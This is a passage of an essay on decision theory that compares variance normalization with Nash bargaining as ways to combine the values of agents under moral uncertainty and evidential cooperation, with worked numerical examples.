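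Any measure would prevent the splitting problem, but different measures give different variances. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities that person would assign before having any evidence. If they used the person's current beliefs instead, the exchange rate between theories would change whenever the person learned something. Max-mean normalization, which Sepielli raised, requires a similar choice. The LessWrong post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* favors a version that compares a utility function's best policy with a random one, but says that "random policy" isn't well defined.

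Applying variance normalization to several people also raises the question of whose prior to use. The authors answer that differing beliefs are a problem for any method of combining preferences, as they were for Harsanyi's sum. That is a fair defense of variance normalization against its rivals, but it leaves cooperators without a shared measure.

### Objections from moral philosophy

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalization can require a plan that is worse under every theory. Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories and know that a forthcoming paper will raise your credence in one of them to 60%. You will then choose between a safe option, rated 4 under both theories, and a risky option, rated 5 under the newly favored theory and 1 under the other. With two options, variance normalization follows the more credible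 theory, so you will take the risky option whichever theory the paper favors. If a given theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will favor it. The expected value of your plan is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under either theory, compared with 4 for the safe option.

This counts against normalization within a decision. Normalizing across all possible decisions might avoid it, but Gustafsson finds the measure this requires ad hoc and sees no reason why what you should do now should depend on your past priors. Committing to a plan beforehand would also avoid the loss, but Gustafsson rejects this because you would have to ignore new moral evidence. That reply has less force against cooperators. The case resembles Oesterheld's cake maker, where resetting the weights on day two left both agents with lower expected utility. Those agents learned which flavor the machine made, which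 is not evidence about whose preferences deserve more weight.

Even an option that nobody wants can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether animals have moral status. Three of the applications are serious ones:

| Application | If all sentient creatures count | If only humans count |
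|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |

With equal credences and equal variances, Abdullah should fund the disease program. A fourth applicant then proposes injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals, which rates −50 under the first theory and 0 under the second. Abdullah would never fund this, but including it increases the variance of the first theory's ratings so much that, when we equalize the variances again, cash transfers narrowly win.

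Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the variance only over Pareto optimal options, which removes the problem here. They also compare normalization with bargaining between theories, and tentatively judge at least one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness to be better. Tarsney doubts that any general method of comparing theories succeeds, and proposes comparing only theories that share enough principles. That would be little help to cooperators whose values have nothing in common.

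Another objection is that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. If little is at stake under a theory, perhaps that theory should have little influence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether an equal say bears on how theories truly compare. But they think an equal say is a reasonable standard when there is no true comparison, or when the true comparison would let a theory you barely believe decide everything.

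### From theories to cooperators

The fairness objection doesn't apply to cooperators, because they are agents and can be treated unfairly. Unlike moral theories, they can also leave the compromise. You can keep giving a theory the influence that your credence in it warrants even if it loses every decision. But a cooperator needs to gain from the compromise as well as have an equal say in it, and equal influence can make it worse off than it would be with no compromise.

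This happens in the 100-to-1 example. Suppose every way of dividing each agent's units between the two causes is equally likely. If x is the share of a budget that goes to a cause, √x has a variance of 1/2 − (2/3)² = 1/18. The variance is 100 times as large for the first agent's 100 units and unchanged for the second agent's single unit, so each cause's value has a variance of 101/18, or about 5.6. Because the variances are equal, the weights are too. The outcome is therefore the same as under range normalization, about (7.78, 7.78), and the first agent again gets less than the 10 it started with. Oesterheld's case of the millionaire and the beggar thus counts against variance normalization too.

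It fails because the variance depends on how much a cause could receive, not on who owns the resources. We could count resources separately. Plant (2022) does this for moral uncertainty in *Wheeling and dealing*, giving each theory's representative a share of your resources in proportion to your credence in the theory and letting the representatives bargain. But multiplying the weights by resources doesn't work. With weights of 100 to 1, the outcome is about (11.00, 0.11), and now the second agent would do better to stay out. If we instead weight the agents by what each can achieve alone, 10 to 1, the outcome is (10.95, 1.09), and both gain, though the second agent only slightly.

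A different measure could also change the result. Suppose each agent gives at least nine tenths of its units to its own cause, and all such divisions are equally likely. The first cause then always receives most of the large budget, so its value varies little, while the second cause's value depends heavily on how much the first agent gives it. Equalizing the variances gives the first cause about 4.5 times the weight of the second, and the outcome is (10.74, 2.39), which is better for both agents than no compromise. But to use this measure, we must already know which agent favors which cause, whereas a fundamental prior reflects no evidence. The second agent would also have an obvious reason to prefer the even measure.

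CLR's procedure, which equalizes gains in variance-normalized units, avoids the first agent's loss. Under the even measure, the two agents' units already match, so the procedure selects the equal-gains outcome, (10.84, 1.84).

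## Treutlein's objection, and bargaining in place of normalization

Treutlein objects that variance normalization can leave a cooperator worse off than no compromise would, as it did the first agent in the 100-to-1 example. An agent who expects to lose from the compromise will not join it, and he thinks this holds for updateless agents too. They may have known little about the other cooperators before learning their own situation, but they had some beliefs about whether the trade would benefit them, and joining has to be worthwhile according to those beliefs.

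To illustrate the problem, he imagines two players with two actions each. Every action adds a fixed amount to both players' utilities, whatever the other player does:

| Action | Adds to player 1's utility | Adds to player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a₁ | 0 | −3 |
| Player 1 chooses b₁ | −1 | 0 |
| Player 2 chooses a₂ | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 chooses b₂ | −3 | 2 |

Player 1 does best for itself with a₁ and player 2 with a₂, so without a compromise both get 0. There are four possible outcomes:

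| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, b₂ | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| b₁, a₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| b₁, b₂ | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If the outcomes are equally likely, both players' utilities have a variance of 2.5, so variance normalization gives the players equal weights. The weighted sum of their utilities is then highest when player 1 chooses b₁ and player 2 chooses a₂, which leaves player 1 with −1 when it could have had 0.

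The example is weaker than it looks, because player 1 can't get more than 0 from any outcome, so no rule could make it gain from a compromise. Treutlein's own model excludes such cases by assuming that some achievable outcome improves on the default for everyone. A defender of variance normalization could reply that player 1 was never a potential trading partner.

Giving player 2 a third action, c₂, which adds 0.5 to player 1's utility and 2 to player 2's, repairs the example. Over the six outcomes the variances are now about 2.64 and 2.47, so the weights are still nearly equal, and the weighted sum still selects b₁ and a₂. But this time both players could have gained. If player 1 chooses b₁ with probability 0.4 and player 2 chooses c₂, player 1 gets 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and player 2 gets 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2.

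This counts against variance normalization but not against Oesterheld's requirement that everyone gain equally. If player 1 chooses b₁ with probability 0.375 and player 2 chooses c₂, each gains 0.125. Treutlein suspects that every method that doesn't pick an outcome directly may have problems. That seems right about range and variance normalization, but not about the equal-gains criterion, because the two normalizations fix the weights regardless of what anyone would get by default.

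### Choosing the outcome before the weights

Treutlein proposes that cooperators first choose an outcome and then work out which weights lead to it. For the choice he turns to a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. If dᵢ is what agent i gets at the default outcome and xᵢ is what it gets under a proposed one, the Nash bargaining solution is the achievable outcome that maximizes

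(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ),

counting only outcomes that leave nobody below the default.

The scale of each utility function no longer matters. Doubling one agent's utilities doubles the product for every outcome, so the same outcome still has the highest product. Adding a constant to an agent's utilities raises xᵢ and dᵢ equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

In the 100-to-1 example, Nash's rule maximizes (u₁ − 10)(u₂ − 1) on the circle u₁² + u₂² = 121. The result is about (10.58, 3.02), which the agents reach by weighting the first cause about 3.5 times as heavily as the second. The first agent gains 0.58 and the second 2.02. Equal gains in the original units led to (10.84, 1.84), so the second agent does much better under Nash's rule.

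The weights here are inversely proportional to the gains, since 2.02 is about 3.5 times 0.58, as they are in the Nash bargaining solution in general. So if we multiply each agent's utility by its weight, everyone gains the same amount. In this sense Nash's rule satisfies Oesterheld's criterion and also supplies the missing scale. But the scale depends only on which trades are available, so we can't use it to judge whether one agent's gain matters as much as another's.

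As in Oesterheld's cake-cutting game, the weights alone may not determine what the agents should do. In the repaired example, player 1 chooses b₁ with probability 5/12 under Nash's rule, for gains of 1/12 and 1/4. With the corresponding weights of 3 to 1, a₁ and b₁ contribute equally to the sum, so a player who knew only the weights couldn't tell how often to choose b₁. In the cake-cutting game, Nash's rule gives the three players gains of about 1.83, 3.67 and 0.92. It determines how much cake of each flavor each player should end up with, but not who should send it.

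Nash's rule also follows from a short list of conditions:

- Nobody ends up below the default.
- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- Changing the units or zero point of someone's utility function makes no real difference.
- Swapping the players' labels makes no difference either.
- Deleting outcomes that the players wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

Treutlein also describes a replacement for the last condition, due to the economist Terje Lensberg. It requires that if we fix what some players get and let the others renegotiate, they reach the same result as before.

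The condition about deleted outcomes is disputable, because an agent might see outcomes that favor it as bargaining leverage. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that accounts for each agent's best outcome by giving every agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Treutlein objects that this rule gives too little to agents who share a goal. Suppose three players divide a surplus of 1, and two of them have the same utility function. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives half the surplus to the shared goal, as if one player held it. Nash's rule gives it two thirds, because the shared gain appears twice in the product.

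Treutlein has reservations about the condition on labels because it ignores how much each player contributes, which he thinks should affect what is fair. One can drop this condition and raise each agent's gain to a power before multiplying. For agents who are unsure whom they are trading with, he follows Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's suggestion to use the prior probability of each type of agent as its exponent. The result then stays the same if we divide one type into two identical ones. But the choice of exponents can matter a great deal, so the dispute over weights could easily become a dispute over exponents. If the first agent's exponent in the 100-to-1 example is ten times the second's, the outcome moves to about (10.88, 1.60).

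Treutlein's case for Nash's rule depends partly on how likely distant reasoners are to find it. He suggests that it could be a Schelling point, a solution that people choose without communicating because it stands out. The rule is simple, and several sets of conditions lead to it. In a model where two parties take turns making offers and negotiations may break down after any refusal, their agreement also approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the chance of a breakdown approaches zero. Treutlein adds that Google Scholar searches return more than ten times as many papers for Nash's rule as for Kalai and Smorodinsky's, though he admits that Nash's fame and head start may explain some of this. The habits of human economists are weak evidence about other civilizations. The rule's simplicity is better evidence, but he acknowledges that the inference from "I chose this rule" to "they chose it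 too" is a judgment of psychological plausibility.

Equilibrium analysis doesn't narrow the choice. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about everyone's actions in which each agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking it. If the default is that everyone pursues their own values, the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium, but so is every other outcome that is at least as good for everyone as that default. In the 100-to-1 example, this includes every point on the circle where both agents gain.

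### A default set by threats

Nash's rule doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a default outcome. One candidate is a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can for itself given what the others do. With additively separable utilities, this means that everyone pursues their own values, which gives (10, 1) in the 100-to-1 example. In 1953 Nash proposed a different default for ordinary bargaining, in which each side chooses what it will do if talks fail, aiming to get the best deal from the talks.

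Treutlein gives an example in which the choice of default changes the outcome substantially. Two players get 3 each in the Nash equilibrium and could get 4 each by cooperating. Player 2 can also threaten an action that would lower its own payoff from 3 to 2 and player 1's from 3 to −3. If this threat sets the default, the Nash bargaining solution is (2.5, 4.75), which leaves player 1 worse off than in the Nash equilibrium. If the equilibrium is the default, the solution is (4, 4).

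Treutlein doubts that threats should count, because cooperators without contact can't make explicit threats and it seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion. But he doesn't rule threats out, since whatever makes bargaining theory relevant to agents who never bargain might make threats relevant too. The outcome under threat is also a dependency equilibrium, so requiring a dependency equilibrium doesn't exclude it.

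### Groups that do better alone

With more than two cooperators, some may prefer a compromise among fewer of them. Bargaining theory usually assumes that the deal fails unless everyone agrees, but superrational cooperators can leave someone out. Treutlein therefore wants outcomes to be stable, meaning that no group can guarantee each of its members more by leaving the compromise.

The Nash bargaining solution can fail this test. In his example, players 1 and 2 can each produce 3 for themselves, 2.5 for each of players 1 and 2, or 2 for each of the three players. Player 3 can produce 3 for itself or 0.5 for each of the others. Without a compromise, everyone gets 3. The Nash bargaining solution is about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), so player 3 gains twice as much as either of the others while still serving only itself. Players 1 and 2 would get 5 each, rather than 4.33, if they cooperated only with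 each other.

In another of his examples, the problem comes from the Nash equilibrium, where players 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 gets 15, mostly as a side effect of what the other two do for themselves. All three would do better at (6, 6, 17). But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by pursuing a shared goal, which leaves player 3 with only 5. No achievable outcome gives them 8 each and player 3 at least 15, so no stable outcome leaves everyone at least as well off as in the Nash equilibrium.

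Finnveden describes a similar case with money. Two players can cooperate in a way that earns them $2 each and costs a third player $2. If all three cooperate, their combined gain is only $3, so giving the first two players $2 each would leave the third with a loss. Finnveden suggests that the third player might still join in order to lose, say, $1.50 instead of $2. That makes sense only if the third player assumes the other two will cooperate anyway and measures its gain from −$2, not from zero.

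Treutlein's proposed fix changes the default in much the same way. Each agent's default becomes the best it could get if the others formed whatever groups and Pareto optimal compromises were worst for it. This accounts for the possibility that the others leave the agent out, but not that they threaten it. In the example where player 3 started with 15, its default falls to 5. Treutlein proves that, if utilities are additively separable, a stable outcome always exists under these assumptions, and any such outcome gives everyone at least the new default.

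His own examples show that the new default may not lead to a stable bargaining solution, although he presents it as one that does. With defaults of (5, 5, 5), Nash's rule selects (7, 7, 11), but players 1 and 2 can still get 8 each without player 3. In the other example, the new default is still (3, 3, 3), so Nash's rule gives players 1 and 2 the same 4.33 as before, and they still have reason to leave. Both examples have stable outcomes, but a different rule would have to select them. The problem doesn't arise in the 100-to-1 example, where the only alternative to cooperating is to act alone.

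### Cooperators in different situations

Any shared rule also requires agents in very different positions to reason alike. Lukas Gloor's CLR post lists many ways they may differ. Some values are more common, better known or easier to benefit than others, and some people have more reason to think about cooperation. If such a difference influences an agent's choice, that choice is weaker evidence of what agents in other positions will choose.

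Gloor thinks this complicates the compromise but doesn't make it unworkable, because agents can follow the same general procedure even when it leads them to do different things. However, they risk misjudging which procedure they are following. People with popular values might be content to reason crudely about what others want, but they can't then expect people with obscure values to do the same, since those people stand to lose from it.

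According to CLR, including more value systems does not always improve the compromise. Each addition brings in more agents who might help, but everyone must then divide their attention among more values. The gains come from shared priorities and from people doing what they are well placed to do, not from the number of participants. An ideal reasoner would include everyone, but people with limited time may do better to concentrate on values they know well. Cooperators in different places may then be summing different sets of utility functions.

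*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of objections and replies, proposes a more abstract commitment that very different agents could share: to do one's best from now on for the combined values of the agents one cooperates with. It acknowledges that agents may still disagree about the default and about which compromise to choose. It also treats "the agents one cooperates with" as a common description, although the phrase may refer to a different group for each agent. Suppose A's decisions correlate with B's, and B's with C's, but A's don't correlate with C's. A then has reason to count two utility functions, its own and B's, while B has reason to count all three. They may still gain from trade, but they no longer share a single sum to maximize, so by Treutlein's theorem on common weights they will generally miss some of the possible gains.

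Jim Buhler goes further in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a 2023 essay that he now regards as superseded by DiGiovanni's. He argues that two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents hold compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. He thinks that agents who reason alike usually share an origin, which would also have shaped their values, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike are more likely to share an ancestor than to have evolved convergently. The agents who correlate with us would then mostly either share our values or have values that we can hardly predict. Buhler concludes that our own utility function is probably our best estimate of the compromise function.

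Weaker correlations can reduce the gains from trade without eliminating them. Treutlein shows that doubting whether other types of agent will cooperate has much the same effect as believing that they are rare. Suppose two types are equally common, but each expects three quarters of other agents to be of its own type. They can still maximize the sum of their *expected* utilities, but because each expects little help from the other, this requires each to weight its own values three times as heavily as the other's. If returns grow with the square root of resources, the compromise improves each type's prospects by only about 5%, compared with 41% if each expected half of other agents to be of its own type. With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources, the improvement falls from about 93% to 30%.

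Finnveden works out when a trade can still benefit both sides. Imagine many agents who want paperclips and many who want staples. An agent of the first type can make six staples for the cost of one paperclip, and one of the second type can make one paperclip for the cost of one staple. Each agent's decision to cooperate makes others of its own type 20 percentage points more likely to do so, and agents of the other type 10 points more likely. The first figure determines what cooperating costs an agent's values, and the second determines what they gain. A deal that benefits both types exists if

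(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6 × 1 > 1.

The left side is 1.5, so they can trade. But if an agent's influence on the other type were 8 points instead of 10, the left side would be 0.96, and no choice of weights would make the trade worthwhile for both. The units of utility cancel out, as they do in Nash's rule.
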